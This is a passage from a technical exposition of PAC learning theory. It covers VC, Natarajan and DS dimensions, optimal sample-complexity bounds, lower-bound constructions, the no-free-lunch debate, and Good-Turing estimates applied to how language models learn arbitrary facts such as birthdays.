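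The proof groups the inputs by how likely a trained function is to mislabel them. The inputs that it mislabels with probability about 2^(−i) have a total probability of at most order i · 2^i · d/n, because a larger group would have supplied enough training examples for the function to do better on it. One function's errors on this group therefore have a probability of at most order i · d/n, a bound that does not shrink as i grows. But two independently trained functions both mislabel such an input with probability about 4^(−i), so their joint errors on the group have a probability of at most order i · 2^(−i) · d/n. The sum of these bounds over all the groups is only a constant times d/n.

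Training the three functions on separate thirds of the data can work better than letting their training sets overlap. Simon had proposed training them on the first third, the first two thirds and all of the data, which gives two of them more examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues construct families in which this does worse than using separate thirds, by a factor that grows like the logarithm of a logarithm.

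A learner with an optimal average error may still do very badly on a few samples, so its error may not be optimal with high probability. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proposed in the 1990s, has an average error of at most d/(n + 1). For a dimension of 1,000,000, about 100 million examples bring that average down to 1%. But in 2023 Aden-Ali and others found cases in which, with probability δ, the algorithm's error is of order d/(δn). In those cases, keeping the error to 1% with a probability of 99% would take about a hundred times as many examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues conjectured that the vote of three has no such weakness. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved this in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* by bounding the averages of high powers of the joint error. Rare large errors would dominate these averages, so the bound limits how often they can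 occur. Rawal found the first proof, and the two then used GPT-5.5 Pro in finding a much shorter one.

The sample complexity of a family of dimension d is therefore of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Doubling the dimension roughly doubles the number of examples, and so does halving the tolerated error. Greater certainty is cheap by comparison, since reducing δ from 1% to one in a million adds only about 9/ε, times a constant.

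But the constants can be enormous. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove an error of at most 10⁷(d + ln(1/δ))/n, which for a dimension of 1,000,000 and an ε of 1% gives 10¹⁵ examples, far more than the 1989 figure of 8.3 billion. Their result shows how the number grows but is no use for planning a data set. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) cites a much smaller constant for another learner, which needs at most 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/ε examples, or about 964 million in the same case.

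Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, obtain the optimal average error with an argument similar to the double-sample argument. They arrange 2n examples in n pairs, toss a coin for each pair to decide which member the learner trains on, and then measure how much the learned function's errors reveal about the coin tosses. A function that had merely memorized its training examples would reveal many of the tosses, because its errors would fall on the other members of the pairs. For an arbitrary consistent function, they can guarantee only that the amount revealed is at most about d log n, but for a randomized majority vote of five functions it is at most of order d.

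### When no function in the family is right

In the market where a tenth of the papayas are overripe, the best threshold has an error of 10%, and there may be no consistent function to choose. The natural learner picks the function with the fewest mistakes on the examples. The number of examples needed is now of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where ε is the permitted excess over opt, the error of the best function in the family.

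The square arises because random fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of examples. In the realizable case, a single mistake rules a function out, and a function with a 1% error makes its first mistake after about 100 examples on average. In the overripe market, even the best threshold makes mistakes, so the learner has to count mistakes to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 11%. Over n examples, the observed error rate of a function whose true error is 10% typically differs from 10% by √(0.1 × 0.9/n), or 0.3/√n. Reducing this gap to one percentage point takes 900 examples and reducing it to half a point takes 3,600, so halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed.

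Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such fluctuations, implies that a given function's observed error rate misses its true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Summing this probability over a finite family H shows that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples make all the observed rates accurate to within ε/2, with probability at least 1 − δ. The function with the lowest observed rate is then at most ε worse than the best one, because the learner may underrate the error of its choice by ε/2 and overrate that of the best function by ε/2. For a thousand functions, with ε at 5% and δ at 1%, this formula gives 9,765 examples instead of 231. For infinite families, a double-sample argument again replaces |H| by the growth function, and a finer technique called chaining removes the remaining logarithm. When opt is well above zero, choosing the function with the fewest mistakes is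 already optimal up to a constant, and no vote is needed.

Between the two cases the number of examples changes gradually. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner whose error is at most

opt + C · ( √(opt · (d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where C is a constant, and a lower bound of the same form shows that this is the best possible order. If opt is zero, the square root vanishes and only the realizable rate remains. In general the number of examples is of order (d + ln(1/δ)) · (opt/ε² + 1/ε). With an opt of 10% and an ε of 1%, the last factor is 1,100, compared with 100 in the realizable case. The simple 1/ε² would have suggested 10,000.

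The square does not depend on noisy labels. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study cases like the overripe market, in which every input has one fixed label but the true function may lie outside the family. If inputs almost never repeat, a learner sees each input's label at most once and cannot tell fixed labels that follow no pattern from coin tosses. The square then remains for thresholds and for any other family whose functions can disagree on an unlimited number of inputs.

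Memorizing helps if any two functions in the family disagree on at most K inputs. For a fixed δ, Ben-David and colleagues prove that on the order of K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that some families need that many. Their learner combines memorizing the labels it has seen with choosing a function that fits well. The only remaining difficulty is with inputs too rare to appear in the examples.

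## Why no learner can manage with fewer

On a shattered set, the labels a learner has seen don't help it predict the rest. Suppose all inputs come from a shattered set of d points, each equally likely, and a coin toss decides the correct label of each point. A learner that has seen the labels of half the points still gets half of the others wrong on average, whatever it does, so its average error is at least 1/4.

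The coins are only a proof device. If a learner's error averages at least 1/4 over all labellings, it is at least 1/4 for some labelling. Because the family shatters the set, it contains a function with that labelling. Another learner may do well on that function but will do badly on a different one in the family.

This argument shows that the number of examples must grow with d, but it does not explain the factor 1/ε in the upper bounds. When all d points are equally likely, about 3.9d examples bring the average error down to 1% and 6.2d bring it to 0.1%, so a tenfold reduction takes only 1.6 times as many examples. For the upper bounds to be tight, some other distribution must be much harder.

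### One common point and many rare ones

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, found such a distribution. They prove that if d is at least 2, ε at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100, every learner needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples. For a dimension of 1,000,000 and an ε of 1%, that is about 3.12 million.

The proof starts from a shattered set of d points and gives one of them a probability of 1 − 8ε. The other d − 1 points share the remaining 8ε equally. In the example, the common point accounts for 92% of draws, and each rare point comes up about once in 12.5 million draws. The common point's label is always yes, and a coin toss decides the label of each rare point.

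In a sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, a fraction 8ε land on rare points on average. That is (d − 1)/4 examples, or about 250,000 of the 3.12 million. Even if they all landed on different points, three quarters of the rare points would remain unseen. To see more than half the rare points, the learner would need at least twice the average number of rare draws. The probability of this is at most e^(−(d−1)/12), by a standard bound on such deviations.

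If the learner has seen at most half of the rare points, at least (d − 1)/2 are unseen, and it mislabels half of those on average. Each mistake adds 8ε/(d − 1) to the error, so the average error is at least 2ε. As before, the learner's average error must be at least this large for some fixed labelling.

An average error of 2ε cannot come from only a few bad samples, because the error on any sample is at most 8ε, the total probability of the rare points. This limit holds because the proof assumes the learner already knows the common point's label. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds ε. The average error is then at most 8εp + ε(1 − p), which reaches 2ε only if p is at least 1/7.

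The learner's probability of failing is therefore at least one seventh of its chance of seeing no more than half of the rare points. When d is 2, the proven lower bound on that chance is only 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 8%. The learner then fails with a probability of at least 1.14%, just above the 1% that the theorem allows. When d is a million and the learner has 3.12 million examples, it is practically certain to miss more than half of the rare points, so it fails at least one time in seven.

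The theorem covers learners that have unlimited computing time, use randomness or choose functions outside the family, such as majority votes. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used it to show that some known methods were already close to optimal. One was Valiant's 1984 algorithm for rules that answer yes when every condition on a list holds. With 20 yes/no measurements there are 3²⁰ such rules, since each measurement must be yes, must be no or does not matter, and the dimension is at least 20. For an ε of 5% and a δ of 1%, 532 examples are enough by the finite-family bound, and at least 12 are necessary by the lower bound. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of measurements, but their constants differ widely.

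In *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, Devroye and Lugosi (1995) raise the lower bound to (d − 1)/(12ε), which is 8.3 million examples when d is one million and ε is 0.01. They give each rare point a probability of 1/n, so it appears once on average in a sample of n.

The limit on the average error can be calculated almost exactly. A point of probability q is missing from a sample of n examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and a guess at its label is wrong half the time, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ/2 to the average error. This contribution is largest, at about 1/(2en), when q is about 1/n. No learner can therefore guarantee an average error below about (d − 1)/(2en), where d is the VC dimension, and reaching 1% with a dimension of a million requires 18.4 million examples. For the family of all labellings of a million points, that number is also enough under any distribution. It is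 half the earlier figure of 37 million because the learner now tosses a coin for each label it has not seen.

### Why rare cases are the hardest

The same family can be easy or hard to learn, depending on the distribution. Take all labellings of a million points again, with an average error of 1% as the goal. If only ten of the points ever come up, all equally often, 38 examples are enough. If all million come up equally often, it takes 3.9 million. The worst case takes 18.4 million, and in it a single point has 94.6% of the probability while the other 999,999 share 5.4%.

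The hardest distribution for a family of large dimension thus has many cases that are each rare but have a total probability several times the tolerated error. If the rare cases had a total probability below 1%, the learner could ignore them. If they had much more than 5.4%, the learner would see more of them. Under the hardest distribution, nearly 19 of every 20 examples repeat a label the learner already knows.

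A single rare point is enough to make the number of examples grow with 1/ε. The bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues does not help with thresholds, whose dimension is 1, but a simpler argument does. Suppose slightly more than 5% of papayas have a softness of 0.3 and all the others have a softness of 0.8. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 disagree only about the harder papayas. A buyer who has seen none of those must guess, and for at least one of the two thresholds the guess is wrong at least half the time. After 76 papayas, the chance of having seen no hard one is still just over 2%, so the chance of failure is above 1%. Every learner therefore needs at least 77 papayas to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% probability, and the simple learner's 90 is close to the best possible. In general, this argument gives a lower bound of order ln(1/δ)/ε, which Blumer and colleagues had already proved.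 Together with the bound for many rare points, it matches the optimal upper bound up to a constant factor.

*Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) uses the same construction, with the common point as an "anchor", for learners that get less information. The learner sees an input, proposes one of several labels and finds out only whether it was right. Suppose there are 365 possible labels and all inputs have the same one. Every example then tests one possibility, so the learner needs at most 364 examples, however small ε is. But if the label is unknown only for one input, which comes up slightly more than once in a hundred draws, the learner can test a label only when that input appears. Ruling out 364 labels then takes about 36,000 examples.

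Noisy labels make rare points even harder to learn, because seeing a point once is no longer enough to determine its label. Devroye and Lugosi let the label of each rare point vary from draw to draw, with one answer slightly more likely than the other. If the better answer appears 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 sightings still picks the wrong one about 15% of the time. They prove that any learner's average error can exceed opt, the error of the best function in the family, by an amount of order √(opt · d/n), so the opt/ε² term in the upper bound is unavoidable.

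### Infinite dimension

A family of infinite dimension shatters sets of every size, so the lower bound applies for every d, and no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution. The sine rule's family has infinite dimension even though it has only one parameter, ω. Suppose a learner receives a million examples, each drawn with equal probability from the first billion points of the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. The family shatters this set of points. The learner sees at most one point in a thousand, so for some value of ω it does hardly better than chance, with an average error of at least 49.95%.

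Together with the upper bounds, this shows that a family is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, provided the family is well-behaved in a technical sense.

Devroye and Lugosi point out that the bad distribution here depends on the number of examples. A learner with ten billion examples would do well on those billion points, but it would fail on a large enough set. On any one distribution, learning may still succeed eventually. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the family contains every possible labelling of them. Whatever the distribution, a learner that remembers its examples will eventually have seen the numbers that make up 99% of the probability. But nobody can say in advance how long this will take. An earlier theorem by Devroye shows that for any learner and any rate of improvement, however slow, some fixed distribution keeps the average error above that rate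 at infinitely many sample sizes.

### No free lunch

A buyer who assumes nothing about papayas has to allow every function, and the family of all functions shatters every set. Applying the simple argument to this family gives the no-free-lunch theorem. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, if n is at most half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a distribution and a true function for which the learner's average error is at least 1/4. Another learner, one that always outputs this function whatever the examples are, makes no errors.

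The theorem implies that no learner can succeed on every problem from data alone. A learner also needs some prior preference among functions, which machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias. Choosing a function family is one way to supply it.

David Wolpert, who proved the first theorems of this kind in the 1990s, drew the much stronger conclusion that, on average, "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate his reasoning with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner who has tried six kinds has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Of the four possible cases, any prediction is right about both kinds in one, about one kind in two, and about neither in the fourth. The learner's average error on the unseen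 kinds is therefore 1/2, and the same is true of every other learner, including one that deliberately picks the function with the most mistakes on the examples.

On this reading, no learner has any justification. The conclusion resembles the philosopher David Hume's argument about induction, the practice of inferring the unobserved from the observed. Hume argued that such inferences assume that nature is uniform. Logic cannot prove this uniformity, and arguing from past uniformity would already assume it.

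### Does any learner have a justification?

Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every labelling, which amounts to assuming that the unseen labels are coin tosses. All learners then do equally well on average, because the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that learning is impossible in such a world by definition, and that Wolpert gives no good reason to think we live in one. A calculation shows how extreme the assumption is. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely inputs with coin-toss labels, and we pick any thousand functions before the labels are tossed. The chance that even one of those functions has an error of 40% or less is at most about two in a million.

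Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the worst-case theorem, which does not rely on this average. But they argue that many standard methods take both a set of examples and a function family as inputs, and that we should judge such methods relative to the family. Choosing the function with the fewest mistakes from a finite family H gives an average error within √(ln|H|/(2n)) of the best function in H, under any distribution. With a thousand functions and 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points. Choosing the function with the *most* mistakes gives an average error within 1.9 points of the worst function. The second method can therefore have the lower average error only if the best and worst functions differ by less than four points, and then the choice of method hardly matters. This is a good answer to Wolpert because it gives a reason to prefer the first method without assuming which functions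 are likely.

The VC dimension gives no reason to trust one family of functions over another with the same dimension. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that reversing the labels of any fixed set of inputs, for every function in a family, leaves the VC dimension unchanged. For example, we can reverse the answers of the papaya thresholds whenever the third decimal digit of the softness is odd. The new family still has dimension 1, and 90 papayas still suffice if the true function belongs to it. But in a market where ordinary thresholds work, the reversed rules would be wrong about half the time.

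Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish a justification relative to a family of functions, which exists, from an absolute one, which does not. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adds that the theory limits how far a learner falls short of the best function in its family, while how good that function is depends on what we know about the problem.

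Data can help choose the family. A buyer could train one learner on ordinary thresholds and another on reversed ones, then compare them on papayas that neither was trained on. A few dozen would normally be enough to choose between them. This is a simple form of cross-validation, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee for it. With m candidate learners and n examples, half of them kept for testing, the average error of the chosen function exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m/n). For a thousand candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points.

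But somebody has to draw up the list of candidates. For N possible inputs there are 2ᴺ ways to reverse labels, and if the list included them all, ln m would be about 0.69N. The guarantee would then be worthless unless the examples outnumbered the possible inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about learning from earlier problems. However many problems a learner has solved, every function remains logically possible for the next one, and each is compatible with equally many continuations. Experience therefore cannot select a family without some assumption that connects old problems to new ones. This does not show that experience is worthless, because counting all continuations equally is Wolpert's assumption again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that justifying each assumption by an earlier inference leads to a regress, and eventually to Hume's problem of induction.

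Ebtekar and colleagues propose starting from what a learner could actually use. Their ideal predictor, a version of Solomonoff induction, combines the predictions of all computer programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. The programs can also use any information already available, such as files or the web. Another predictor can do much better only if its program contains additional information about the data. For example, a program that lists next year's sports results would predict them much better, but nobody can write it this year. This guarantee is also relative, but it compares the ideal predictor with all the predictors people could find rather than with one chosen family. The ideal predictor cannot be computed, and the guarantee applies to a penalty like the cross-entropy loss, not to the number of wrong answers.

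Neural networks show that a learner can do better than the worst case. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others, who trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, so the family they could learn was extremely flexible. Yet the same kinds of network did well on new pictures when trained with real labels. This is consistent with the lower bound, which makes a small dimension necessary only for a guarantee that holds under every distribution. A learner with a large dimension can still succeed under a particular distribution, as these networks did by picking up regularities in real pictures.

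With random labels, the networks did badly on new pictures. Wolpert's assumption is true here because the experimenters made the labels independent of one another and of the pictures. Both sides of the dispute agree that in this case a learner can remember the labels it has seen but can only guess the others. The same is very nearly true of people's birthdays.

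## Facts without a pattern as a function family

Kalai and colleagues turn the birthday example into the Arbitrary Facts model. Each question has a list of possible answers, such as the 365 dates, and the correct one is chosen independently and uniformly at random. "I don't know" is a valid response to every question. Questions come up with fixed but arbitrary frequencies, so the model covers both Einstein and people whose birthday appears only in an obituary. Each question also has its own probability that a training example about it gives the correct answer rather than "I don't know". Each answer can be written in only one way, as when a user asks for a birthday as a day and month.

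The lower-bound proofs also used random draws, but only to show that every learner does badly on at least one function in the family. The Arbitrary Facts model assumes that the facts themselves are drawn at random, so a learner does badly on typical functions, not just on one. Real facts are not literally random. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) uses a very similar model and calls it a null model, because it removes every regularity that a learner could exploit.

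### One dimension per question

Kalai and colleagues describe their model as a special case of high VC dimension but do not calculate the dimension. It equals the number of questions with more than one possible answer.

As before, an input is a question paired with a possible answer, and the label is yes if the answer is valid. The family contains one function for every way of assigning correct answers to the questions. Suppose the questions ask for people's birthdays, and we pair Ada with 3 July, Ben with 15 June and Cleo with 1 January. A function that gives Ada and Cleo these birthdays and Ben any other date produces the labels yes, no and yes. The family also contains a function for each of the other seven labellings, so it shatters the three pairs. In the same way, it shatters m pairs for m people, so its VC dimension is at least m.

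Any set of more than m examples must include either two dates for the same person or an "I don't know". If it pairs Ada with both 3 July and 4 July, no function can label both pairs yes, because Ada has only one birthday. An "I don't know" is always valid, so no function can label it no. The VC dimension is therefore exactly m.

Having more than two possible answers per question does not raise the VC dimension. A million people and 365 dates give 365 million pairs and 365^1,000,000 functions. The base-2 logarithm of the number of functions is about 8.5 million, but the dimension is only one million, the same as for a million questions with two possible answers each. Allowing several ways to write a date would not raise the dimension either. "14 March" and "March 14th" always have the same label for the same person, so the family cannot shatter a set that contains both.

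The extra dates make learning only slightly harder, as we can see from a simple learner that answers yes to "I don't know" and to the pairs it has seen labelled yes, and no to everything else. It is wrong only on true pairs it has not seen, and each person has at most one. The earlier bound for a learner that remembers its examples therefore still applies. For a million people, about 37 million examples are enough to reach an average error of 1%, whether the list has two dates or 365.

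### The cost of memorizing

Suppose each question is about a single yes/no fact, such as whether a given person was born in the first half of the year. A learner remembers the labels it has seen and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. If the labels are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, no other learner does better on average. The average error is half the expected *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next question did not appear in the training examples.

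Berend and Kontorovich (2011) show in *The Missing Mass Problem* that with d questions and n examples, the expected missing mass is at most d/(en). The coin-tossing learner therefore has an average error of at most d/(2en). For a million facts and an error of 1%, this bound gives the 18.4 million examples of the previous section.

Berend and Kontorovich also prove which distribution makes the missing mass largest. Up to about d + √(2d) examples, or 1,001,400 for a million questions, it is the one in which all questions are equally common. With more examples, it is like the distribution in the lower-bound proofs, with one common question and the others equally rare. Each rare question has a probability just above 1/(n + 1).

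A learner with an error of 1% can still not know many of the facts. Under this worst distribution, each rare fact has a probability of about 1/e, or 37%, of not appearing in 18.4 million examples. The learner has therefore not seen about 368,000 of the million facts, and it gets about half of those wrong. Its error is only 1% because questions about them rarely come up.

Wang and colleagues instead assume that all questions are equally common in the test. If the learner has seen M of the N facts and each has K possible answers, the unseen facts add (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K) to its error. For yes/no facts, the learner must therefore have seen 98% of them to reach an error of 1%.

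The learner needs even more examples when some of them answer "I don't know." If only one example in ten about each person gives the fact, the learner may need ten times as many, or 184 million.

### Facts that follow a rule

Structure can greatly reduce the dimension. Suppose a rule with 20 binary settings determines the answers to a million yes/no questions. There are 2²⁰ possible rules, and shattering d points requires at least 2ᵈ functions, so the dimension is at most 20.

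For example, suppose there is one question for each number from 0 to 1,048,575, written with 20 binary digits. Each of 20 settings determines whether one digit position counts, and the answer is yes if an odd number of the digits that count are 1s. The dimension is exactly 20. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288 each contain a single 1, so each setting controls the label of exactly one of them. A learner who sees these 20 labels can work out all the settings, and therefore the answers to all the other questions.

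Random examples work almost as well. Any two of these rules disagree on exactly half the numbers, so if all numbers are equally common, a given wrong rule fits n random examples with probability 2^(−n). After 27 examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is less than 1%. For the same number of arbitrary facts, also equally common, a learner needs 4.1 million examples just to bring its average error down to 1%. Yet the two tables of answers may look much alike. For every rule in which at least one digit counts, half the answers are yes, and their order can seem haphazard to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

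The VC dimension is a property of the family of functions that the learner assumes, not of the facts. But assuming a small family does not help with arbitrary facts, because a small family chosen in advance will almost certainly contain no function close to the truth, as with Wolpert's coin-toss labels.

### Partly predictable facts

Many facts are partly arbitrary and partly determined by a rule. Twins, for example, nearly always share a birthday. If they always did, the family of possible birthday assignments for half a million pairs of twins would have a dimension of only 500,000, even though it covers a million people. Wang and colleagues study a more general case, in which one base fact determines the answers to a block of c questions. The dimension is then the number of base facts, which is the number of questions divided by c.

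Birth years, unlike facts without a pattern, can be partly predicted from school classes. Suppose a million pupils are in 40,000 classes of 25, and each class takes children born between one September and the following August. Knowing a class's intake narrows a pupil's birth year to two possibilities. If births are spread evenly over the year, guessing the later one is right about two thirds of the time. Without the class, a guess among 80 equally likely years is right one time in 80.

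The VC dimension is still one million. If we pair each pupil with the later of the two years possible for their class, every labelling of these pairs can occur, because each pupil could have been born before or after New Year regardless of their classmates' birthdays. The dimension counts the undetermined facts without measuring how uncertain each one is.

Knowing the intakes does lower the average error, because the learner is wrong about roughly a third of the pupils it has not seen instead of nearly all of them. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for an average error of 1% falls from about 36 million to about 12 million. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than the reduction from a rule that determines every answer.

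Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, analyze such mixtures by dividing the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts: what it has learned about general rules, its memory of the facts those rules leave open, and any excess memory of which examples were in the training set. Identifying one of 80 equally likely birth years takes about 6.3 bits. Once the class is known, choosing between the two remaining years takes about 0.9 bits, because one is twice as likely as the other. Knowing the classes therefore removes most of the information a learner must remember about each pupil but leaves the dimension unchanged.

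Xu and colleagues also point out that learning a rule cannot replace remembering the arbitrary facts it applies to. However well a learner knows the admission rules, it cannot work out from them whether a particular pupil was born in November or March.

### Choosing among many answers

So far the learner has judged whether a proposed answer is correct, but when asked for a birthday, it has to produce a date. The function it learns then assigns one of many possible answers to each question, so the yes/no definition of shattering no longer applies.

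*On Learning Sets and Functions* (Natarajan, 1989) extended the definition to such functions. A family shatters a set of questions if we can name two different answers for each question so that, whichever of the two we choose for each, some function in the family gives all the chosen answers. The *Natarajan dimension* is the size of the largest set that the family shatters in this sense. When there are only two possible answers, it equals the VC dimension.

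For birthdays, the two answers for every person can be 1 January and 2 January. Every combination of these answers is possible, so the Natarajan dimension for m people is m, the same as the VC dimension for judging pairs. Natarajan used "dimension" for the logarithm of the number of functions, which is often easier to calculate. He proved that no shattered set is larger than this logarithm, but for a million people's birthdays the logarithm is 8.5 million, while the largest shattered set has one million people.

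The coin-tossing argument also applies here. Even a learner that knew each person was born on 1 or 2 January would have to guess between the two dates for everyone it had not seen. With all 365 dates possible, a guess is wrong 364 times in 365 instead of half the time. In the worst case, learning a million birthdays with an average error of 1% therefore takes about 36.7 million examples, twice as many as for yes/no facts. Adding more possible answers would barely increase this number, since a guess is already almost always wrong.

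*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) describes a limitation of the Natarajan dimension. When the number of possible answers is bounded, a family is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite, but this can fail when the number is unlimited. In 2022, Brukhim and others constructed families of Natarajan dimension 1 that no learner can learn. They proved that learnability depends instead on the DS dimension, which Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced in 2014.

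The DS dimension is the size of the largest set of questions that satisfies a weaker condition. Functions in the family must produce a finite collection of complete answer lists such that, for every list and every question, another list in the collection differs only in its answer to that question. For example, suppose a doctor works the morning, evening or night shift, and a nurse works either the same shift or the next one, with morning following night. In each of the six permitted rotas, we can change either person's shift alone and get another permitted rota, so the DS dimension is 2. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no two of the doctor's shifts allow the same two shifts for the nurse.

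*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* explains what each dimension controls in its own analysis. The DS dimension controls whether the learner's shortlist contains the correct answer at all, and the Natarajan dimension controls how hard it is to choose from the shortlist. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (2026) established the optimal number of examples when some function in the family is always right. It is of order

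(D + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where D is the DS dimension. As Li (2026) notes in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, this becomes the usual VC formula when there are two answers. Neither dimension can exceed the number of questions, and for arbitrary facts both equal it, so the distinction makes no difference to birthdays.

The number of possible answers does matter for the learner described earlier that must guess and finds out only whether its guess was right. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) shows that the number of examples this learner needs grows with the number of alternative answers, summed over all the questions. For a million birthdays, with 364 alternatives each, that sum is 364 million.

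Allowing "I don't know" has the opposite effect. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study questions for which any of several correct answers is acceptable. Their version of the Natarajan dimension counts a question only if no single answer belongs to every possible set of correct answers. In the Arbitrary Facts model, "I don't know" belongs to every such set, so this dimension is 0, and a learner that always gives that response never makes an error. Judging whether a given date is someone's birthday is as hard as before, with a dimension of m. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but such a model would poorly match training text that often gives the answers.

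### The "exponential data" error

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) says that completely eliminating hallucinations on open-ended questions about arbitrary facts is "infeasible without exponential data". If this means exponential in the number of facts, it is wrong. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of facts, as the bound d/(2en) shows for yes/no facts. At 1% error, one million facts need 18.4 million examples in the worst case, and two million facts need 36.8 million.

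The paper's own theorem does not support the exponential claim either. It says that learning m independent yes/no facts requires at least on the order of

(m/ε²) ln(m/δ)

examples. Going from one million facts to two million multiplies this expression by only about 2.07 when δ is 0.1%. Mohsin and colleagues themselves remark just after the theorem that the requirement grows linearly with the number of facts.

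The theorem also overstates the requirement. Its proof uses a bound on how many examples are *enough* as if it were a bound on how many are *necessary*. If a million facts are equally common and every label is correct, 20.7 million examples include all of them with 99.9% probability, and a learner that remembers them then makes no errors. But the formula grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and for an ε of 1% it gives 207 billion examples, before any constant factor. Squaring ε is appropriate when labels are noisy or no function in the family is right, but neither is true here.

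Two exponential quantities may explain the confusion. The first is the number of possible tables of answers, which is 2^1,000,000 for a million yes/no facts, but the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of that number. The second is the number of possible questions, which can double with each binary digit added to their length. If every possible question had its own arbitrary answer, the number of examples needed would be exponential in the length of the questions. If there were also no limit on their length, no finite number of examples would be enough for every distribution. But for a fixed list of people, each additional person adds only one to the dimension.

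## Rare facts and the probability of the unseen

The VC dimension of a million people's birthdays is one million no matter how often texts mention each person, but how much a learner learns depends on those frequencies. If everyone comes up equally often, a learner with a million examples has missed about 37% of the people, and 37% of new questions are about someone it has not seen. If a hundred celebrities account for 99% of the million examples, the learner has missed about 99% of the people, but only 1% of new questions are about people it has not seen.

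The VC dimension gives only an upper bound on the expected missing mass, the earlier d/(en), which is also 37% here. The missing mass of a real corpus depends on its particular distribution and may be far below this bound. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, but the examples are enough to estimate the missing mass.

### Counting what appears once

Alan Turing found the method during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, retell an account by Turing's colleague I. J. Good. For part of the Enigma key, the operator picked a three-letter sequence from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. Operators tended to pick entries that someone had already used, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was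 that the current sequence had been used before.

Turing's answer, which Good published in 1953, is now called the Good-Turing estimate. The probability that the next item is new is roughly the share of examples whose item appears exactly once. If we remove one example from the sample, its item is missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. Any example could have been the last one drawn, so the share of examples whose items are missing from the rest estimates the chance that the next item is new.

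The algebra is short. An item of probability p is absent from n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and then it makes up 1/n of the sample, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of singletons. Summing over all items gives

E[share of singletons in n examples] = E[missing mass after n − 1 examples].

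The estimate is slightly too high on average because it reflects the probability of the unseen after n − 1 examples rather than n. McAllester and Schapire prove that this bias is at most 1/n.

Suppose a corpus has 20 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Seven are about Albert Einstein, four about Marie Curie, three about Charles Darwin and two about a village teacher. Four other people get one sentence each, so the estimated probability that the next sentence is about someone new is 4/20, or 20%.

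Suppose the sentences came from a source that is 35% Einstein, 20% Curie and 15% Darwin, with 1% for each of 30 obscure people. The corpus includes five of the 30, so the true missing mass is 25%. Over all possible samples of 20 sentences from this source, the estimate averages 25.8% and the missing mass averages 25.4%. The five obscure people in the corpus account for 30% of its sentences but only 5% of the source. The 25-point difference equals the total probability of the 25 people missing from the corpus.

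### What to count

Kalai and colleagues adapt the estimate to training data in which some of the answers are "I don't know". Their singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once, not counting "I don't know" responses, divided by the number of training examples. If one of the two sentences about the teacher states only that the birthday is unknown, the teacher becomes a singleton and the rate rises to 5/20. Kalai and Vempala had earlier called facts that appear once "monofacts".

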